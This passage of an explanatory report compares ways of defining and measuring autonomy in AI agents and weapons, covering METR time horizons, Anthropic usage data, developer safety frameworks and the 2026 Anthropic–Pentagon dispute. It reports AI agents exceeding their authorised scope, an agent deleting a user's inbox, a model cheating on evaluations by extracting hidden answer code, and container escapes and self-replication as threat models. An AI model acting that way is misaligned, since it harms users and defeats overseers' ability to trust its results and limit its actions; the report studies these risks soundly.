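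Mirsky is mainly interested in when an agent should disobey. She assumes that every agent above L0 has a lasting mission, such as keeping a blind person safe. A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car shows disobedience at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle shows it at L3, because it briefly takes control. At L5 there are no instructions to refuse, so disobedience would mean rejecting the mission itself. In one of her examples, an AI that runs a farm switches to a crop outside its original mission.

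It is unclear whether Mirsky's top level, L5, includes goal autonomy. Her introduction says that a fully autonomous agent may generate and revise its own goals, but her L5 farming AI normally serves the mission it was built for and revises only its strategy. Totschnig would call revising only strategy solution autonomy. Mirsky also wants human designers to keep ultimate control, so her "full autonomy" does not mean freedom from them.

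*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study Mirsky co-authored, applies her scale to language-model agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted someone's inbox in the case Willison reproduced. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, long-term memory and unrestricted use of the command line. It could also edit its own operating instructions. Every half hour, the software prompted it to check whether anything needed attention.

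Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents appeared to operate at L2. The agents could send emails, run commands and manage files, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners. They often got stuck during setup and asked for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. But getting stuck and waiting is not enough for L3, which requires an agent to monitor its own limits and start the handover itself.

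The agents sometimes passed suspicious emails to their owners, which looks like L3 behaviour, so whether they qualify as L3 depends on what "reliably" means. The study gives no threshold for how often an agent has to recognise its limits. The threshold would probably need to be stricter for surgery than for vacuuming.

An L2 label might also be falsely reassuring, because it describes what these agents were able to judge and not what they were permitted to do. Their owners had let them do almost anything on the owners' machines. An L3 agent with the same permissions would probably be safer, because it would recognize when to stop.

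### One coding agent on three scales

A hypothetical coding agent shows how far the results can differ. Every evening, a software company gives it a list of bugs. It plans a fix for each one, edits the code and runs the tests without asking anyone. A programmer must approve its changes before they go into the product. If it misinterprets a bug, it usually fails to detect the mistake and submits a wrong fix with high confidence.

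This agent is at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because its user is an approver. They put the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at the same level, and GitHub's Copilot agent at Level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably grade this agent A.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because it does most of the work but depends on a person for the critical decision. On Mirsky's scale it is only at L2, since it doesn't detect when a task is beyond its abilities.

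Two changes to the agent would affect its levels differently. The company could remove the approval step and leave only a log and an off switch. Or it could keep the approval step but improve the agent until it reliably recognises when it doesn't understand a bug and returns the bug to a programmer.

| Version | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 4 | 3 | 2 |
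| No approval step | 5 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| Recognises its limits | 4, or 3 if it also asks for advice | 3 | 3 |

The entry of 2 for the agent without an approval step depends on treating Mirsky's levels as cumulative, as Shapira and colleagues do. A reader using only her definition of L4 might put the agent at that level, because it works continuously and a person can still stop it.

Removing the approval step raises the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale, even though its judgement hasn't improved. Teaching the agent to recognise its limits makes it more autonomous by Mirsky's definition, but it may then consult people more often, which would lower its level on Feng and colleagues' scale. A company that announced "our agent has moved up a level" could therefore be reporting a safety improvement or the removal of a safeguard.

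### Whether one number is enough

Critics of single scales object that one number hides several properties. NIST's three axes for unmanned systems were an early answer, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer another. They grade an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy, so a regulator who saw only that grade would treat them alike. But AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude gets a 3 because it can operate a computer. AlphaGo also gets a 1 for its range of tasks, and Claude gets a 3.

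Efficacy depends on the surroundings as well as the agent. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, an agent with moderate power gets a 2 in a simulation, a 3 if it acts on the world through people, and a 4 if it acts on physical objects directly. Connecting a model that controls a simulated crane to a real crane could therefore raise its efficacy grade by two without changing its autonomy grade.

Even a real difference in autonomy may have little effect on risk. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a Level 4 agent that can do so only after its user clicks "approve". The risks are similar because a user who wants the money will click, but a safety test that counts only what agents do unaided would rate the first agent as more dangerous.

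The main defence of simple scales is that people have to act on them. A driver needs to know whether to watch the road, and four separate grades would not help them decide at 120 kilometres an hour. Regulators also need categories they can attach rules to. China's new standard requires cars at Levels 3 and 4 to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Regulators could hardly write such a rule without first saying which cars it applies to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that, without gradations for AI agents, the same rules would hold back harmless systems or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight.

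The defence is strongest for cars, because people can use SAE's number to answer a practical question about one task. It is weaker for agents, because people need to know different things about them. A user may want to know how often an agent will interrupt, while a security team wants to know what it can access, and one can change without the other. Mitchell and colleagues' levels instead measure how far a model controls its program.

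Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" as a compromise. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, so that other developers could check a single number. The certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing a database, for example, the developer would have to apply for a new certificate.

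## Measuring autonomy for safety purposes

A certificate for an agent's level of autonomy is only as reliable as the test behind it. Ezenkwu and Starkey wrote in 2019 that there were no metrics for their attributes of autonomy. Developers and evaluators now publish many figures as measures of autonomy, but one may describe what an agent's code permits and another how hard a task the model can finish.

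### Reading the code without running it

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses AI agents without running them. It examines an agent's orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes a language model's output to tools and other agents, to judge whether the system can carry out decisions without human oversight, which is a form of operator independence.

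A rater grades the agent's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern its possible impact, namely the actions it can take and the environment it acts in. The other three concern oversight: how freely the agents in a system interact, when they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

Most of the grades depend on settings. In AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, an agent whose human input setting is "always" asks a person for input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. Another setting controls whether the agent's code runs in a container, which keeps the code from directly altering the host computer.

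Three researchers gave each of ten applications built with AutoGen five grades for autonomy. Eight got the highest grade for actions because they could run any code, and seven got the highest grade for human input because they never consulted the user. GPT-Academic always consulted the user, but it could run any code outside a container and had no set limit on how long its agents interacted. AutoTx never consulted the user, but it could use only prepared tools and ran in a container. Averaging each application's five grades would hide these differences.

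The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. If all three grades were equally common, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that two raters agreed about 76% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. Agreement was lowest for actions, the attribute that matters most for harm, with a kappa of only 0.30, or about 53% agreement on the same assumption. Raters had trouble grading actions because developers can add tools of their own that are easy to miss.

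The method is cheap and safe, and researchers could eventually use it on thousands of programs. It also showed that most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, so whoever chooses those defaults affects many products at once. But the grades don't depend on the model, so an application would get the same grades if its developer replaced a weak model with the best one available. The code can also give a false impression of oversight if one agent chats with the user while directing several others that never consult anyone.

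### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, which code inspection does not show. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

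METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. In simplified form,

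chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

METR's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If s were 0.6, a value invented for this example, the model would have a 23% chance of success on a task four times as long, which would take a person about nine hours. For an 80% chance, the task could be no longer than about 28 minutes. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would probably care more about the 28-minute limit.

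The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed.

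The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The tasks are now barely long enough to measure the newest models. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) reported that the whole collection had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

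If a model succeeds at more than half of even METR's longest tasks, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, is longer than any task METR has tested. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. A few failures on very easy tasks can distort that shape by flattening the whole curve, which can push the 50% horizon further out. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

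METR updated its evaluations in November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

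A time horizon measures an agent's capability on well-defined tasks. METR says it isn't the length of time an agent can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The test hardly measures operator independence, because every agent works without human help, whether its horizon is a minute or a day. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they don't test goal autonomy either.

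AI seems to manage shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' own data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's equivalent figure, the 80% horizon, was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster, which would reduce the four hours to 24 minutes. But newer models should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two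 with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

### How people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies what people let agents do. Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, so it depends on the model, the user and the product. The company analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million separate actions by agents that other companies had built on its models.

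One measure of autonomy is the length of a turn, from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious work.

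Turn length also depends on how fast the model produces output. Anthropic sells a mode in which one of its models does this 2.5 times faster. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes in this mode, and the agent would look less autonomous despite doing the same work.

Anthropic also counted approvals and interruptions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. Measuring only approvals would make this shift look like a loss of oversight.

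Claude Code can also limit its own independence by stopping to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In Mirsky's terms, this looks like an agent that recognizes when to hand over control, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

Claude scored each individual action from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. The two scores often differed. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.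 However, customers may have people checking an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own longest turns of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence for an overhang, because METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take a person and requires only a 50% chance of success. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

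### Who leads the research

Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index covers only Anthropic's own AI research and development. By this measure, Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, or mistake a confident report for leadership. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how closely people supervised the work or how much of it was important. It could include both work whose supervisor reran every experiment and work whose supervisor only skimmed a summary.

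OpenAI's measure is more concrete. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are still the company's own estimates, but they show which kinds of work the agents could complete.

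Four outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how AI use affected the company's progress, and reported in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told them that most of the progress came from people working with AI rather than from fully autonomous contributions.

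Acceleration is a poor measure of autonomy, because a tool can speed up work without doing anything on its own initiative, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. The acceleration estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

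### High on one measure, low on another

The measures can disagree about the same agent because what a model can do, what its owner permits and what people actually ask of it are separate matters. Three invented agents show how this happens:

| Agent | Time horizon | Code inspection | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model that has to ask before every action | Long | Low autonomy for human input | Short turns, many approvals |
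| Weak model with free use of its owner's computer, left on all night | Short | High autonomy | Long turns, no approvals |
| Strong model with the same freedom, whose owner only has it correct spelling | Long | High autonomy | Very short turns, no approvals |

The weak model might be the most urgent problem, since an agent needs little skill to delete an inbox. The spelling corrector looks harmless in any record of its use, but its owner could give it a much more ambitious task tomorrow without changing any settings. The automation index depends on both capability and use, because Claude can lead a project only if it is able to and Anthropic lets it. A rise in the index could therefore mean that the models have improved or that Anthropic is letting them do more.

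### Autonomy in the developers' safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Several early versions treated autonomy as a danger in itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked "model autonomy" alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model could reach the most serious level by surviving and copying itself in the outside world, or by doing AI research entirely by itself. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this category with "AI self-improvement" and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research categories, which have no thresholds of the same kind.

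Anthropic made a similar change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards partly to early signs that a model could replicate and adapt on its own. The October 2024 version replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, reached when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It also added a threshold for AI research, which a model could cross by automating a junior researcher's work or dramatically speeding up progress.

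Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed autonomy as one of four risk areas in May 2024. The autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers. The February 2025 revision dropped this area but kept thresholds for AI research. It also added levels for instrumental reasoning, to detect when a model might be able to undermine human control.

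The newer categories are closer to specific harms, and companies can define them without settling what autonomy is. But they also cover different machines. By helping a thousand researchers who each approved every step, a model could dramatically accelerate AI research while acting with very little independence from its operators. A model that copied itself onto rented computers and did nothing else might not accelerate research at all.

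People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the acceleration threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes it has, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The threshold depends on the word "dramatic," which is vague enough to allow both views.

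### Acting outside the authorised scope

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope while pursuing tasks people had assigned them. This requires only solution autonomy, since an agent can choose a forbidden way to pursue the goal it was given.

Code inspection could show in advance that an agent can reach the internet or run any program. However, an agent that never misuses this access would get the same grades as one that does. Inspection could also miss the danger if an agent escaped from its container through a security flaw, because its settings would still list it as contained.

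The time horizon doesn't capture this problem well. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon is longer if METR counts such runs as successes than if it counts them as failures, but readers couldn't learn from either figure that the model had broken the rules. They can learn that from the separate rate of cheating, so it is the most useful figure here for anyone worried about unauthorised actions.

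Anthropic's usage data might include an interruption if somebody noticed the agent going too far. Its risk scores could be high for an obviously dangerous action, but each score covers only one action, and a break-in may consist of many steps that look ordinary. Under the automation index, an agent could still count as having led a research project even if it took the project's data from a server it had no permission to use.

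Testing how much a model speeds up research doesn't fill the gap either. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it examined how much the model might speed up Anthropic's research and said it was not trying to assess alignment, roughly whether the model behaves as people intend.

A more direct measure would compare a complete log of what an agent did with a written list of what it was allowed to do, and count the runs in which it went beyond the list. The list is harder to produce than the log. For example, a programmer who tells an agent to get the website working again has probably not said whether it may restart the server, use a colleague's password or call the hosting company.

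## Autonomous weapons: how the definition sets what is restricted

A commander who launches a weapon has to decide beforehand what it may attack, but some weapons make part of that decision after launch. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for more than a decade, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The definition matters in these discussions because a government that defines "autonomous weapons" narrowly enough can promise to give them up and still keep every weapon it owns.

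### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The word "further" means a weapon can be autonomous even if a person has to activate it. A weapon is also still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it, though the department then calls it "operator-supervised".

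Under the same directive, a *semi*-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It can track those targets and decide when to fire. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

The current directive has "operator" where the 2012 version had "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not let a computer count as the operator.

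The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes autonomous weapons in similar terms, as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further human intervention". They react to their surroundings using a "target profile", which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* explains as a generalised approximation of a type of target. The user therefore can't determine in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

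The UK Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed predefined rules in response to its sensors counted only as automated.

China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper. The weapon is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, and nobody can terminate it once it has started. It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that extend its abilities beyond human expectations. In 2022, China applied this list to "unacceptable" weapons and added a category of "acceptable" ones, which can be highly autonomous as long as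 humans control them and can suspend them at any time.

None of the four definitions requires goal autonomy. The American and Red Cross definitions concern operator independence. The British one requires a good deal of solution autonomy, because the machine must work out what its commander is trying to achieve. China's list combines operator independence with learning and the lack of any way to stop the machine.

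### A munition that hunts for radar

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a commander wants to clear a route for aircraft through enemy air defences. She launches a munition that will search a square of 20 by 20 kilometres for up to three hours. Its memory holds the pattern of signals that one model of air-defence radar gives off. When the munition detects this pattern, it dives at the source without asking for human approval. It has no radio link to the commander, and its software never changes.

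This munition is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it selects which radar to hit, while the commander chose only an area and a model of radar. If she instead knew where one particular radar was, and timed the launch so that the munition would find only that one when it began searching, the same weapon would probably count as a semi-autonomous "fire and forget" munition under the directive.

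The munition is also autonomous under the Red Cross definition. Its stored signature is a target profile, and the commander doesn't know which radar the munition will find, or when.

The British definition does not cover this munition, because comparing radar signals with a stored pattern does not involve understanding the commander's intent. If her aircraft get through safely while the munition is still circling, it will dive at the next matching radar, whereas a system that understood why she launched it might call off the attack.

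China's definition doesn't cover the munition either. The munition is lethal, and nobody controls it after launch or can call it back, but it attacks only one kind of target and never learns, so it lacks two of the five characteristics. China's 2018 paper does not state that a weapon must have all five, but if any one were enough, every ordinary bomb would qualify because it is lethal. The munition also fails China's test for "acceptable" weapons because nobody can suspend it, so it seems to belong to neither of the categories from 2022.

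Small changes to the munition show what each definition responds to:

| Weapon | United States | Red Cross | UK (2017) | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The munition as described | yes | yes | no | no |
| The munition with a radio link for calling it off | yes | yes | no | no |
| The munition with a commander who approves each attack | no | no | no | no |
| A version that learns to attack new kinds of target and that nobody can stop | yes | yes | no | only if it also attacks indiscriminately |
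| A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | yes | yes | no | no |

Weapons much like this munition already exist. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, quotes a UN report on weapons in Libya programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The UN report called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Establishing whether a weapon chose its target in a particular attack is harder, since the same drone may have a mode in which a person chooses.

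### Why a narrow ban is easy to accept

Most armies could accept a ban on weapons with all five of China's characteristics, because no sensible commander wants a weapon that she can't stop, that strikes indiscriminately and that may develop new abilities during a battle. Armies could keep using the radar-hunting munition under such a ban. In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under its own definition, China would have had to give up little.

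The UK's position had a similar weakness. Its 2017 doctrine said the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This promise was easy to keep because the doctrine's definition required a weapon to understand a commander's intent, and nobody knew how to build one that did. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition the following year as "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments.

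There is still a reasonable case for a narrow definition. Engineers can test weapons that follow fixed rules, and armies have used some of them for decades. A machine that interprets its orders or rewrites its own software would pose a different problem. A treaty that put both kinds in one category might deal mostly with familiar weapons and contain little about the new danger.

However, a weapon can follow a predictable rule and still have unpredictable results. The munition will always dive at a matching signal, but its commander can't know whether the enemy will have moved the radar next to a hospital by the time it strikes. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and both duties depend on what is near the target during the attack. This is why the Red Cross defines these weapons by how they work and not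 by how sophisticated they are. Many use simple software with no machine learning.

### What a broad definition takes in

A broad definition has the opposite problem, because it includes defensive weapons that armed forces have relied on for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first appears on radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 83 seconds. If eight arrive together, a sailor who must approve each shot has roughly ten seconds for each missile. A ban on every weapon that meets the American definition would forbid the gun's automatic mode.

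The US directive doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must review and approve most of them before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden or massed attack and select only equipment, not people, as targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines, although a mine also attacks without further intervention once laid.

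The munition is an offensive weapon, so it would go through the full review. Officials would check, among other things, that it operates only for a period and in an area that match the commander's intentions, and that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this phrase means people are broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The phrase does not require anyone to approve each attack. A broad definition places little burden on the department because it leads only to a review, which the department carries out itself.

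The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons broadly but would ban only some of them. ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy* recommends prohibiting those that are unpredictable or are designed or used to apply force against people, and strictly restricting all others. The ship's gun could stay in service under this proposal. The munition would probably be legal too if its effects were predictable enough, with limits on matters such as where and how long it may search. Its case is less clear than the gun's because people operate radars and the attack may well kill them.

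### The Geneva talks

Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The group's November 2024 draft characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. This wording covers the munition and is much closer to the American and Red Cross definitions than to the older British or Chinese ones.

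The "or" in that draft could make a large difference. Suppose an officer selects a particular command truck from a photograph, and a missile later has to recognise the truck on a crowded road. The missile identifies the target but doesn't select it, so it might fall within the characterisation as drafted, whereas "and" would exclude it. Under the US directive, the missile would probably count as semi-autonomous.

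By 2026 the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible set of rules, according to Anews, but had not settled whether the rules would be legally binding. Anews describes the weapons under discussion as able to select and engage targets without human intervention "in those functions", so a weapon would not be exempt just because a person decided to switch it on.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163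 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week.

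States can agree on a definition and still disagree about a treaty. The United States has used a broad definition in its own policy since 2012, yet it has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. A state can keep its weapons from being restricted by insisting on a narrow definition, or by accepting a broad one and refusing to be bound by the rules attached to it.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. Countries that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines did this and agreed on one in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty could have a broad definition and strong rules, but it would not bind some of the states most likely to build the weapons.

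### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The same uncertainty about wording affected a 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The department had never been allowed to use Anthropic's model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

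Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He argued that today's AI models are too unreliable to power such weapons and that proper guardrails don't yet exist. He accepted that these weapons might prove critical for national defence, and did not object to partially autonomous ones like those in use in Ukraine. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he also worried about oversight of a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot.

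The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth focused on who makes military decisions, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

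Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks for the department, gave examples of what he wanted. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, one was a defence against a Chinese hypersonic missile with only 90 seconds to respond. Another was a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base sleep. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for some of his scenarios, but that he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

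The two sides disagree about what Anthropic offered. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* cites people familiar with the administration's view, who said Amodei had suggested the department check with Anthropic during a missile attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. In court, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call in real time for an exception.

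The two sides defined "fully autonomous weapons" differently, so both could say they opposed them. After its launch, the radar-hunting munition selects and attacks a target with no human in the loop, so it appears to be fully autonomous in Amodei's sense. Parnell's phrase might not cover it, because a commander decides to launch it and chooses the area and the type of radar. If those decisions count as human involvement, hardly any weapon operates without human involvement.

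Supervised weapons are harder to classify. The laser on the base is autonomous under the department's directive even if a guard can switch it off. Amodei's phrase "out of the loop entirely" might not cover it, depending on whether someone who watches but doesn't approve each shot counts as being in the loop. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's definition with "full autonomy" and contrasts it with human supervision, although the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

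A shared definition might have cleared up the missile-defence example, but it would not have settled who could change the rules later. The phrase "all lawful uses" sets no fixed limit on autonomous weapons, because Congress hasn't banned them and the department can rewrite its own directive. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) argues that contracts with AI companies are no substitute for proper public rules. Her point also applies to Anthropic's restrictions, because the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

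On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government more typically gives companies suspected of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. The California court ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In the parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September, finding that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

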